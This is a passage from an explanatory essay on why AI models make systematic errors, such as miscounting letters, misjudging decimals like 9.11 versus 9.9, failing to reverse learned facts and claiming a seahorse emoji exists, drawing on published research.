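The proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, picks the judge's threshold t at random between 0 and 1. The judge then accepts an answer exactly as often as the model would write it. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.7, for example, 70% of thresholds let it through. Correct answers make up half of the judging task, and the judge rejects them at the model's own error rate, so they contribute err/2 to the judge's mistakes. Wrong answers make up the other half. When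 every question has C choices, the model spreads its errors over C − 1 wrong answers, so the judge accepts one picked at random with an average probability of err/(C − 1). Wrong answers therefore contribute err/(2(C − 1)). Adding the two parts gives

average judging error = (err/2) · C/(C − 1)

At least one threshold does as well as the average, and no threshold can do better than opt(G). Rearranging gives the bound. (Questions with more choices only make the judge's average error smaller, so the result still holds for them.)

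Unlike the main bound, this one has no miscalibration term δ. The main bound did not constrain a model that always answers "3 July", because its δ was so large, but here a confident, fixed mistake counts in full.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result with a trigram model, a type that was dominant in the 1980s and 1990s. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of..." both end in "out of", so if the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model must give "her mind" the same probability after both prompts.

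Call this probability q, and let "his mind" have the remaining 1 − q. The model is wrong with probability 1 − q after "She" and with probability q after "He". If the two prompts are equally common, the error rate is

½(1 − q) + ½q = ½

whatever q is. It is higher still if the model sometimes writes something else.

The formula gives the same figure. A judge built from a trigram model has to accept "her mind" after both prompts or reject it after both, and one of those verdicts is wrong. The same goes for "his mind". Every such judge is therefore wrong on half of the cases, which makes opt(G) equal to ½. With C = 2, the bound is 2 × ½ × ½, or ½. (The *Nature* version calls this a hallucination rate, which stretches the word. "She was out of his mind" is bad English more than a plausible falsehood.)

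This is a clear example of model inaccuracy. The word "She" determines the answer and is in the prompt, but no amount of training can make a trigram model use it. A model that used the previous eight words would include "She". However, a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^8 possible two-word contexts and 10^32 possible eight-word contexts, and nobody has enough text to learn what follows each eight-word context. Modern networks can use much longer contexts without needing a separate entry for each one, so they don't have this limitation, though they have others.

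### Letters that arrive in groups

Before DeepSeek-V3 processes the word DEEPSEEK, the software replaces each of its four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) with an identifying number. The number for EEP doesn't show that the token contains two Es and a P. The model can only have learned that indirectly, for instance from passages that spell words out. To count the Ds, it has to retrieve how many each token contains and add them up (1 + 0 + 0 + 0).

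The prompt allowed only a number as the answer, so the model had to do all this before writing its first token. It answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, gets the count right. Before answering, it spells out the word, notes whether each letter is a D, and counts one. Spelling out the word lets the model check each letter separately, which is easier than working out how many Ds are contained in the word's four tokens.

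Kalai and colleagues conclude that, if the two models had similar training data, R1 is the better model for this task. That seems right, but R1 could work through the problem before answering and V3 couldn't. The result therefore doesn't show whether V3 had learned spelling poorly or had learned it well enough but couldn't use it without working through the problem. If V3 gave the correct answer, 1, after being asked to spell the word first, the original miscount would also meet the definition of an access error.

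The case also differs from that of the trigram model, which never receives the word it needs. Here the tokens preserve all the information, because the token EEP always stands for the same letters. A large enough network could store the letter counts of every token and add them up, but tokens make this solution awkward to learn, and training produces a bad one instead. So it is too strong to say that token-based models *cannot* represent letter counts. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues more cautiously call tokens "poorly suited" for the task and leave out the comparison between V3 and R1.

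### Sums by rule of thumb

Tokenisation is a weaker explanation for errors in simple arithmetic. Llama3-8B, a model from Meta, receives every whole number from 0 to 1,000 as a single token, and its training text presumably contains many correct sums. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the internals of this model and three others, and found that their method of calculating falls between a general procedure, like the column addition children learn, and recall of sums memorised from the training text.

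They gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", for which the answer is 158. To find out which parts of the network matter, they ran the model on this prompt but replaced the activity of one part with what it had been on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the swap made 158 less likely, or made the answer to the other sum more likely, that part was involved in the calculation. The parts they identified this way accounted for about 96% of the model's performance on sums it normally gets right. Within the middle and late layers, where the answer takes shape, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, or roughly 1.5% of the total. (A neuron here is one of the many numbers that a layer computes on the way to its output.)

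Most of these neurons respond to simple features of the arithmetic problem. One is highly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every answer in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind, and they call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". No single rule can work out 158, but many rules each add a little to its score, and 158 usually gets the highest total.

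An invented example shows why this produces near misses. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180 and another favours answers that end in 8. Together they favour 158, 168 and 178. A third rule, which favours answers from 150 to 160, should put 158 first. But if that rule responds only weakly to this pair of numbers, a slight accidental bias elsewhere in the network could put 168 first instead. The answer would have the right last digit but be 10 too high. Someone subtracting in columns could make the same error by forgetting to borrow, but the model's method has no borrowing step.

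The best evidence for the mechanism comes from switching rules off. When Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. The model's remaining accuracy makes sense if several other rules still support the right answer. Silencing neurons from many of the rules relevant to a sum reduced accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons from irrelevant rules.

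Their explanation of the model's mistakes rests on weaker evidence. They compared 50 sums the model got right with 50 it got wrong. If anything, more neurons were relevant to the sums it got wrong, so a shortage of rules wasn't the problem. The neurons gave the correct answer only slightly less total support on those sums.

Nikankin and colleagues traced how the rules developed in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies of it from many stages of training. The rules already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance at 23,000 training steps, the earliest stage at which it was good at arithmetic, and they accumulated gradually until training ended at 143,000 steps. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. They suggest that simple strategies may become established early and then be reinforced by further training. This fits what pretraining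 rewards, because each new rule makes the right answer a little more probable on many sums at once. Training can therefore keep improving the model without ever producing a procedure that works for all of them.

That suggests a poor fit more than a limit on what networks can represent. Other researchers have found proper algorithms in small networks trained only on modular addition, the kind used for clock times, though this may not hold for large general-purpose models.

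All four models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to answer without writing out any working. Nikankin and colleagues say their results might not hold for a model that receives each digit as a separate token, since column arithmetic depends on handling digits one at a time. They also chose the categories of rules themselves by looking for patterns that people can recognise.

### When a common answer outweighs the correct one

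In the arithmetic case, the wrong answer depends on which rule is weak. Sometimes the direction of an error is easier to predict. When asked to count the letters in a string, GPT-4 correctly answered 30 for a string of 30 letters, but it also answered 30 for a string of 29, a number people write much less often.

The example comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. The researchers argue that this training leaves traces in everything a model does, much as people suffer from back pain because their spines evolved for walking on four legs. They predicted that accuracy would depend on how common the task is, how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text, and, to a lesser degree, how probable the question is. None of these factors should affect accuracy on a task with a fixed procedure and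 a single right answer.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven such tasks. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| What varied | Task | Accuracy, common or probable version | Accuracy, rare or improbable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translating English into Pig Latin, a children's word game | 42% | 23% |
| The correct answer | Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The correct answer | Reversing a sequence of words | 97% | 53% |
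| The question | Encoding a sentence in a simple cipher | 21% | 11% |

The ciphers replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. McCoy and colleagues encoded a sentence with a shift of 13, and GPT-4 correctly decoded it as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When they encoded the same sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," which is fluent English but has almost nothing to do with the coded text.

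Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, a formula that is rarely used, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

A model that does badly with a rare cipher may have had too few training examples of it, which would be ordinary bad fit. Bad fit does not as easily explain why GPT-4's accuracy falls from 51% to 13% when the decoding procedure stays the same and only the encoded sentence changes, from a probable one to an improbable one. The model seems to combine what it computes from the input with a bias towards text that people are likely to write.

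Such a preference can outweigh the evidence from the input. Suppose that processing the string of letters favours a count of 29 over 30 by three to one, but that 30 is ten times as common in ordinary text. Multiplying the two gives odds of ten to three in favour of 30. Combining evidence this way is sensible for predicting text, because if a misspelt word could be either of two words, choosing the more common one will be right more often. The same method goes wrong when the task is exact, because how common 30 is in text has no bearing on how many letters are in the string.

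McCoy and colleagues chose tasks they expected the models to struggle with, so their percentages are a poor guide to everyday use. The models they tested are also old now. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), the same group repeated many of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained specifically for reasoning. On many of the tests o1 did much better than earlier models, but it showed the same patterns, so reasoning had weakened the bias toward probable text without removing it.

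### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Models' tendency to give the usual answer is easiest to see when they are asked about pictures. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Such models often contain a language model that was first trained on text alone, and that text included many statements that chickens have two legs.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one element in pictures of familiar things and asked five leading models to count. For example, they added a leg to birds and mammals, so that a chicken had three, a stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row to a chessboard. They worded the questions neutrally, as in "How many legs does this animal have?", and checked every picture by hand.

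On unaltered pictures, all five models scored 100%. On altered ones they averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been correct for the unaltered version. They counted the legs of the altered animals correctly only 2.12% of the time. The overall average somewhat overstates their performance, because one of the seven groups of tasks consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 50.87%, about the same as guessing. The average for the other six groups is 11.4%.

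The perfect score on ordinary pictures is weak evidence that the model has learned to count legs, because a model that answers "two" whenever it recognises a chicken would also score 100%. That model would go wrong only on a chicken with an unusual number of legs.

Vo and colleagues tried to find out where in the models the information about the extra leg is lost. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image-processing component, and it identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. So the information is present at an early stage, but a later stage fails to use it. Asking the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, made little difference. Showing them examples of five-legged pumas didn't help either, and the output of some reasoning models included doubts about whether the examples were valid.

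Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of usual answers to 35.12%. This supports the idea that recognising a familiar scene triggers the familiar number. But accuracy rose by only 21 points while usual answers fell by 41, which suggests that many answers became wrong in some other way. These models appear to have a strong tendency to give the expected number and a weak ability to count once that tendency is removed. Models trained specifically to count did better, at 36.02%, and gave the usual answer less than half as often.

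The expected answer can come from a pattern in the picture itself, as well as from facts learned from internet text. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which the number of dots or strokes per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The patterns were new, so the models couldn't have memorised them. When asked about the odd cell, the models answered correctly 22.44% of the time, and 43.45% of the time they gave the number that the surrounding cells implied.

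In two model families, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, the larger models tended to do worse on the altered pictures than the smaller ones. One would expect this if larger models have absorbed the usual facts more thoroughly. People also made errors under time pressure, and their scores ranged from about 45% to 96%. Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok-4, released after their main experiments, gave similarly poor and biased results.

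### How much reasoning and tools have repaired

However, many of these errors come from models that had to answer without working through the problem first. R1 counts the Ds correctly, and o1 improved on many of McCoy's tasks. A model that writes out a subtraction column by column no longer depends on a bag of rules to produce 158 in one step, and a model with a calculator doesn't need to do the subtraction itself.

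This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such errors are permanent. It is also consistent with model inaccuracy as an explanation, and in one respect supports it. Reasoning helps because it replaces a step the model has learned badly with several it has learned well. That can only work if the answer follows from something the model already has. R1 can count the Ds in a word by spelling it out, but it couldn't work out an unpublished birthday through reasoning.

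The repair is least complete for the altered pictures. On counting chess pieces, the three reasoning models in Vo's study all scored above 26%, and the other two scored below 10%. Across all seven groups of tasks, however, the reasoning models averaged about 18% and the others about 15%. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to around 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. Vo and colleagues call the decline overthinking, and it may be, but a model probably also reasons longest about the pictures that are hardest for it, which alone would make long reasoning correlate with wrong answers.

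Part of the trouble is that models often skip reasoning that could help them. o3 wrote no reasoning for 36.1% of the questions. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and enlarging the picture, it used them on only 29.66% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 23.18% to just 25.08%, though it did better on questions where it spent longer using them. Vo and colleagues put the lack of careful work down to overconfidence, since a picture of a chicken doesn't seem to call for it.

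A model's immediate answer therefore still matters, even when the model could do better with more effort. *CounterCount* (2026), a newer benchmark of 554 pairs of pictures, tests that immediate answer in 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. By default, it switches reasoning off and limits each answer to 128 tokens. Like Vo's study, it records how often a model gives the usual number instead of the one in the picture. Low accuracy under those conditions is evidence of a badly learned pattern, but the same model may count better with reasoning switched on.

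## Why a model can extend a pattern in most cases and fail in one

As the example of the three-legged chicken showed, a model can be right about ordinary pictures of animals either by counting the legs or by giving the usual number. This is a case of underspecification, where the training examples fit more than one rule and so don't determine which one the model learns.

### Many rules fit the same examples

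Suppose a model has learned from a thousand yes-or-no questions and is then given ten new ones. There are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to answer the new questions, and all of them are consistent with the training examples. Which one the model picks must therefore depend on something else, namely the design of the network and the training procedure. Researchers call the resulting tendencies to favour some answers over others inductive biases.

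A model may learn a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training example but differs from it elsewhere. The model's error rate is then the probability that a user asks a question on which the two rules differ. When users rarely ask such questions, the model seems to have mastered the task, apart from a few baffling mistakes.

Suppose a program is trained to pick the larger of two decimals, using pairs with the same number of digits after the point, as prices usually have. This example is constructed, and a real model may work differently. Another rule also fits these pairs. If the parts before the point match, treat the digits after it as whole numbers and compare those. For 9.25 and 9.40, this rule compares 25 with 40 and correctly picks 9.40. When both numbers have k digits after the point, each decimal part is the corresponding whole number divided by 10^k. Dividing both whole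 numbers by the same amount doesn't change their order, so the rule never fails on such pairs.

The program fails on 9.9 and 9.11. It compares 9 with 11 and picks 9.11 as the larger number, but the decimal parts are 9/10 and 11/100. Over the same denominator they are 90/100 and 11/100, so 9.9 is larger.

Even when the lengths differ, the rule is often right. Pairing each one-decimal number from 9.1 to 9.9 with each two-decimal number from 9.10 to 9.99 gives 810 pairs. The rule always picks the number with two decimals, because 10 to 99 are all larger than 1 to 9. This is correct for 441 pairs and wrong for 369, counting the nine ties, such as 9.1 and 9.10, as errors. If one comparison in twenty is of this kind and the rest have equal lengths, the program is right about 98% of the time.

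The program saw only decimals of equal length in training, so its error isn't model inaccuracy in the narrow sense. A real language model's training text presumably includes school lessons on decimals and many comparisons of unequal length. It also includes text where the whole-number rule is correct, such as software version numbers, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. If such a model still gets decimals wrong, its error is closer to model inaccuracy, perhaps because the whole-number rule rarely failed in training and so training did little to correct it.

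### What researchers found in models that chose 9.11

At least one model has written out the whole-number rule explicitly. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper about training models to use a search engine and run code, shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, answered when asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The model wrote that both numbers have the same whole part and that 11 is greater than 8, so .11 is greater than .8, and it answered 9.11. Writing out the steps didn't help, because one of them was the faulty rule. However, the steps a model writes don't always match the calculation inside it, and the paper presents this answer as a case study to show what its own method improves.

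*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to how software splits numbers into tokens. The software often splits 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, and 9.9 into 9, a point and 9. The ID numbers of these tokens don't indicate size, and the paper argues that the model compares the last token of each number. That would produce exactly the whole-number rule. But how software splits a number doesn't establish what the network does with the pieces, and the paper adds that the split varies with context.

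More direct evidence about how models handle size comes from work on whole numbers. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on numbers from 0 to 999. Most of the model's wrong sums were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, and about 80% had only one wrong digit. If the model placed numbers on one continuous scale, most of its wrong sums should have been near misses. The paper also tested whether the model could pick the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. On a single scale, a difference in the hundreds should have been the easiest to detect.

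These results suggest that the model represents numbers digit by digit. To compare 9.9 and 9.11, such a model also needs a rule for lining up their digits by place value. If it lines them up badly, it is left with the whole-number rule, which compares 9 and 11.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) examined the mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many features, and labelled the features that seemed relevant. One detects decimals, according to its label, another compares magnitudes, and a third is labelled "Length confusion". The third label fits the whole-number rule, which fails only when lengths differ. But a label is a person's or a program's description of a feature, and showing that the feature causes the error requires intervening on it.

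Their central hypothesis was that the failure depends on the prompt's format. They tested this by comparing the plain question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" with the same question after the label "Q:". If two characters at the start can determine whether the answer is correct, the model must have some way of comparing decimals correctly, and the mistake fits the definition of an access error. The network might then contain both the right rule and the wrong one, much like the many partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic.

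### The reversal curse

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly which decimal comparisons the model saw in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *The Reversal Curse* by inventing the facts the model learned. They tested whether a model that learns "A is B" can also answer questions about B. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can say who the first woman in space was. Language models of the time often could not, a failure the researchers named the reversal curse.

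For their main experiment, the researchers had GPT-4 generate names and descriptions of fictitious celebrities, then paired them at random. For 30 of these people, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description always came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that facts can be reversed. The researchers worded each fact 30 ways in each order it appeared in, which made 3,600 short documents. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents, meaning they continued training the finished model on a small extra set of text. They tested it with new wordings and counted only exact matches.

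| Order in the training documents | Accuracy, question in the same order | Accuracy, question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name, but the zeros are harder to explain this way. To check whether the model favoured the correct name even slightly, Berglund and colleagues compared its probability with that of a random name from the same data. They found no significant difference across four sizes of GPT-3, with three runs each. In 11 of the 12 runs, the correct name was slightly less probable on average.

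"The Reversal Curse" reports four attempts to remove the failure: varying the training settings, repeating the experiment on a Llama model, enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents and using a different method of fine-tuning. In every case, the model still failed to reverse the facts.

In another experiment, some Llama models learned from instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer", and others from instructions that put the answer first. On held-out questions, the models scored above 80% if the instructions had put the question first and below 7% if they had put the answer first.

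The best-known result comes from Berglund and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It could name the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked about each pair in reverse, for example "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" (Tom Cruise). GPT-4 got the child right only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success.

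This result is weaker evidence than the one with invented people. The 1,573 pairs were chosen because GPT-4 could name the parent, which favours that direction in the comparison. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Llama-1 models that had only been pretrained, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child. They also acknowledge that small changes to the prompt could raise the scores.

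### Why learning one direction need not teach the other

The cause probably lies in what pretraining rewards. For a sentence of the form "A is B", the model's log probability is a sum:

log P(A) + log P(is | A) + log P(B | A is)

Training on the sentence raises these terms. The reverse question depends on P(A | B is), the probability of the name after the description, which isn't in the sum. Because the same network computes all of these probabilities, training can still change this one, but only as a side effect.

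Nothing in a model's training checks whether the probabilities it gives after "Daphne Barrington is" are consistent with those it gives after "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is". If the model kept a single table of people and descriptions and read both probabilities from it, one direction would imply the other by Bayes' rule, P(A | B) = P(B | A)·P(A)/P(B). Similarly, a printed telephone directory contains all the information needed to find the owner of a number, but it is sorted by name, so it only helps people who already have the name.

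Berglund and colleagues sketch how this might happen inside the network, but leave a full explanation to others. Training on "A is B" may change the network's representation of A so that it includes information about B. Changing the representation of B as well would help with later questions that start from B. However, each update is "myopic", meaning that it depends on how well the model predicts B from A and not on what the model might be asked later. Studies that edit facts inside models are consistent with this account, because editing a fact in one direction doesn't change it in the other.

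The 30 people who appeared in both orders make this a case of underspecification as well. A model could fit all 3,600 documents equally well by learning that facts hold in both directions or by learning each order as a separate fact. The two solutions differ only for people who appeared in a single order, and for those people GPT-3 behaved as if it had learned separate facts. Berglund and colleagues point out that ordinary text should have favoured the more general solution, because writers often vary the order, and a sentence "A is B" makes "B is A" more likely to appear elsewhere.

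This is a generalisation failure, and it is also a model inaccuracy in the narrow sense as long as each description refers to only one person. "Tom Cruise is an actor", for example, can't be reversed into "The actor is Tom Cruise", because there are many actors. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a later study of the same dataset, notes that every description in it does refer to a single person, so the training documents were enough to determine the answer.

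People also find it harder to recall things backwards, for instance when they recite the alphabet. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as a drop from 96.7% to 0.1%.

### Remedies, and what models do with a fact in the prompt

If the direction of training causes the problem, a model that doesn't train strictly from left to right should make fewer of these errors. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps and can use the words on both sides of a gap. After training on names followed by descriptions, GLM got about 80% of the reversed questions right and Llama got 0%. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Stronger evidence comes from the paper's new fine-tuning method, BICO, which raised Llama's own score by about 70 percentage points.

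In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept the usual left-to-right training but gave the model each text a second time with the word order reversed. Names stayed intact, so a sentence beginning "Daphne Barrington is the director" would end with "director the is Daphne Barrington". With the same data, models trained this way did better than ordinary ones on standard tasks, and with the same amount of computation they did far better on reversals. Golovneva and colleagues also explain that collecting more text doesn't solve the problem, because a few facts appear extremely often and most appear rarely (Zipf's law), so many facts will appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens of training text.

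A model can reverse a fact easily when the fact is in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues noted this about GPT-4. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied it systematically with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned the model on documents about fictitious celebrities or put all the same documents in its prompt, then scored it by which of four names it gave the highest probability. The model was nearly always right on reversed questions when the documents were in the prompt, but it scored close to zero after fine-tuning.

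Random guessing among four names would score about 25%, so the fine-tuned model had learned something that made it do worse than chance. Lampinen and colleagues found that, whatever the question was, it always preferred names that had followed a description during training over names that had only come first. This preference may also explain why the correct name was slightly less probable than a random one in most of Berglund's runs, because some of the random names could have followed descriptions in training.

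So the same network shows different inductive biases depending on how it receives the facts. It seems to have learned in pretraining that statements in a prompt can be reversed, but it doesn't apply that knowledge to facts added by fine-tuning.

Lampinen and colleagues used a model's stronger ability to generalise from its prompt to improve how it generalises from fine-tuning. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse the training sentences and to draw inferences across documents, then added the results to the fine-tuning data. This brought the score on reversed facts about celebrities close to that of a model given all the data in its prompt. Berglund had found that extra rewordings made no difference, but those rewordings always kept the original order, while Lampinen's additions include the reversed sentence. The method works around the reversal curse more than it removes it, because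 the model still has to see a fact in both orders.

In other tests, the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning. One dataset consisted of a hundred comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Another described 110 categories of animals and objects and their properties, with nonsense words replacing all the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Fine-tuning alone led to some correct reversals on this second dataset. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts can help the model make these reversals. If the model has read that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the wings may be enough to connect eagles with birds. An isolated fact about a fictitious director has no such connections. But when training gave only one fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to, even the prompt barely helped with further inferences.

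These experiments all used older models, from GPT-3 and Llama-1 to Gemini 1.5 Flash, so they do not show how strongly the reversal curse affects 2026 models. The explanation suggests that the curse should persist for rare facts when developers train models from left to right on text that states those facts in only one order. Adding reversed or rephrased text to the training data would reduce it, and a chatbot with web search can hide it by putting the relevant page in its prompt. The question about Tom Cruise's mother is no longer a useful test, because articles about the reversal curse have put the reversed fact online. Fine-tuning a current model on facts about newly invented people would be a fairer test.

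### An emoji that doesn't exist

The reversal curse is a failure to extend a pattern that holds, but a model can also extend a pattern to a case where it doesn't. Dolphins, whales, octopuses and tropical fish all have an emoji, but seahorses do not, and a proposal to add one failed in 2018. In a 2025 post on her blog, vgel.me, Theia Vogel asked GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether there is a seahorse emoji, and all three had trouble answering. Typically, a model answers that the emoji exists, prints a different one, identifies the mistake and tries again, sometimes many times.

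Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests two possible reasons for the false belief that a seahorse emoji exists. Many people hold this belief, so the models may have learned it from their text. Or models and people may both infer from all the other sea animal emoji that this one must exist too. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that some people on Reddit and TikTok are quite certain they remember it. The error could therefore be a copied error, an overextended pattern, or a mixture of the two.

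She then examines what happens when the model tries to print the emoji. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which adjusts a long list of numbers that represents the work so far. After the last layer, a final step compares this list with a stored list for every token the model can write and gives the best matches the highest probabilities. The *logit lens* is a method of applying this final step to the numbers from an intermediate layer, to see which token the model would write if it stopped there.

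Spicker (2026) summarises Vogel's findings in *The Model Has No Seahorse*. In the late layers, the model builds something that works like "seahorse + emoji", which is how it would normally prepare an emoji. "Fish + emoji" leads to the token for the fish emoji, but no emoji matches "seahorse + emoji", so the final step selects whatever is closest, such as a horse, a dolphin or a shell. The blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes much the same explanation from Brian Huang.

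As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose the list has only three entries, for "emoji", "sea" and "horse", and the model has produced (2, 1, 1). The model scores each token by multiplying the corresponding entries and adding up the results. The horse emoji, at (1, 0, 1), scores 3. A fish emoji, at (1, 1, 0), also scores 3, and the ordinary word "seahorse", at (0, 1, 1), scores 2. A seahorse emoji, at (1, 1, 1), would score highest with 4, but there is no such token. Slight differences between models then determine whether they print the horse or the fish, which fits Spicker's report that different models print different emoji.

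The wrong emoji becomes part of the model's input for the next token. The mismatch between the promised seahorse and the printed horse then makes a correction the most probable continuation. But the correction fails too, because there is no seahorse emoji to print.

This account explains the strange loop rather well, but it is less clear that it explains the original error. Spicker argues that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and that only its vocabulary is at fault, so more factual training wouldn't help. But whether an emoji exists is a fact about the world, and the model gets it wrong even though it has all the tokens it needs to write "There is no seahorse emoji." A model that correctly says there is no Mount Kilimanjaro emoji has the same gap in its vocabulary but doesn't make the mistake. The missing token therefore explains why the model produces the wrong emoji, but something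 else must explain why it first says that a seahorse emoji exists.

The logit lens can't show where that "yes" comes from. A model that had copied the belief from Reddit and one that had inferred it from the dolphin and octopus emoji could both build "seahorse + emoji" in their late layers. The method also needs access to a model's internal numbers. Outsiders have this for only one of the models Spicker lists, Llama 3, so the account is an inference from similar behaviour for GPT, Claude and Gemini.

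*interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens, warns that the lens shows only part of what happens in a model. Researchers disagree about how far to trust it in early layers. Anthropic has proposed an alternative, the J-Lens, arguing that early layers don't use the same coordinates as the last one. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* tested both lenses on two small, old models, and the logit lens did better in 33 of 34 layers. This disagreement matters less for the seahorse because the claim there is about late layers.

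### Are these just quirks?

Researchers can sometimes predict which way a model will go wrong, which suggests that its mistakes don't all have separate local causes. A sceptic could argue that they do, because version numbers and tokens confuse the model about decimals, web pages happen to mention celebrities before their mothers, and the seahorse is a gap in a list of symbols. Developers could then patch the mistakes one at a time, without learning anything general about how models extend patterns. The usual reply is that the errors aren't random. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* calls failures with numbers "systematic and structural", and cites a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which irrelevant numbers in a maths problem lowered some models' accuracy by up to 65%. Successful predictions are a better reply, such as the one by McCoy and colleagues that common answers would displace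 correct ones.

The reversal curse meets this standard best. GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random, so quirks of web text can't explain the result. Reversing the order in training also reversed the direction in which the model failed. The output format wasn't the cause either, because the same model that never produced Daphne Barrington's name when asked for it produced names like Uriah Hawthorne's 96.7% of the time. Berglund and colleagues also cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found the same complete failure in models they had trained from scratch, which suggests that fine-tuning isn't the cause.

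The evidence on decimals is more ambiguous. The whole-number rule predicts that a model will wrongly favour the number with more digits, and that it will have no trouble with 9.8 and 9.81. The published errors of Qwen and Llama go in the predicted direction, but so would errors from reading the numbers as software versions. A predictable error isn't a random slip, but it could still come from a quirk of the data, which can be just as regular. The two explanations are partly compatible, since text about software may be one reason the model has the wrong rule available. Asking a model to compare 9.9 metres with 9.11 metres would help to separate them, because the unit makes clear that the numbers aren't software versions.

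The seahorse emoji gives the least support to this reply. People explained the behaviour only after noticing it, and their explanation predicts only that the model will print something related to the sea or to horses. A better test would use other plausible emoji that don't exist and that nobody falsely remembers. If models claimed that those exist too, and did so more often when many similar things have an emoji, it would be hard to attribute the error to Reddit posts.

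## Why image generators draw hands wrongly, and how far the comparison reaches

When a model prepares "seahorse + emoji", it combines familiar parts into something that doesn't exist. A six-fingered hand in a generated picture looks like the same kind of mistake. After image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney became popular in 2022, extra, missing and merged fingers were a well-known sign that a picture was artificial. *HandEval* (2025) describes a fake photograph of a boy who had supposedly survived an earthquake on the Nepal-Tibet border. A key piece of evidence that it was fake was his hand, which appeared to have six fingers.

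Hands do seem to be what image generators get wrong most often. *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares five collections of flawed images, and in every one the most common label concerns hands, with shares from 24% to 63%. Part of the reason may be that people notice these errors, whereas a tree with an extra branch still looks normal.

### Explanations from the training photographs

Early explanations for badly drawn hands focused on the photographs that the models learned from. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) reports two of them. The first is that hands are anatomically complex, with many joints and widely varied poses. The second is that hands, though common in large photograph collections, usually fill only a small part of the picture and are often partly hidden, for instance behind a cup.

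Hidden fingers make the pattern harder to learn. A photograph of someone holding a cup may show only three fingers, so a model that learns from such pictures has to learn how many fingers should be visible in a given pose, instead of always drawing five.

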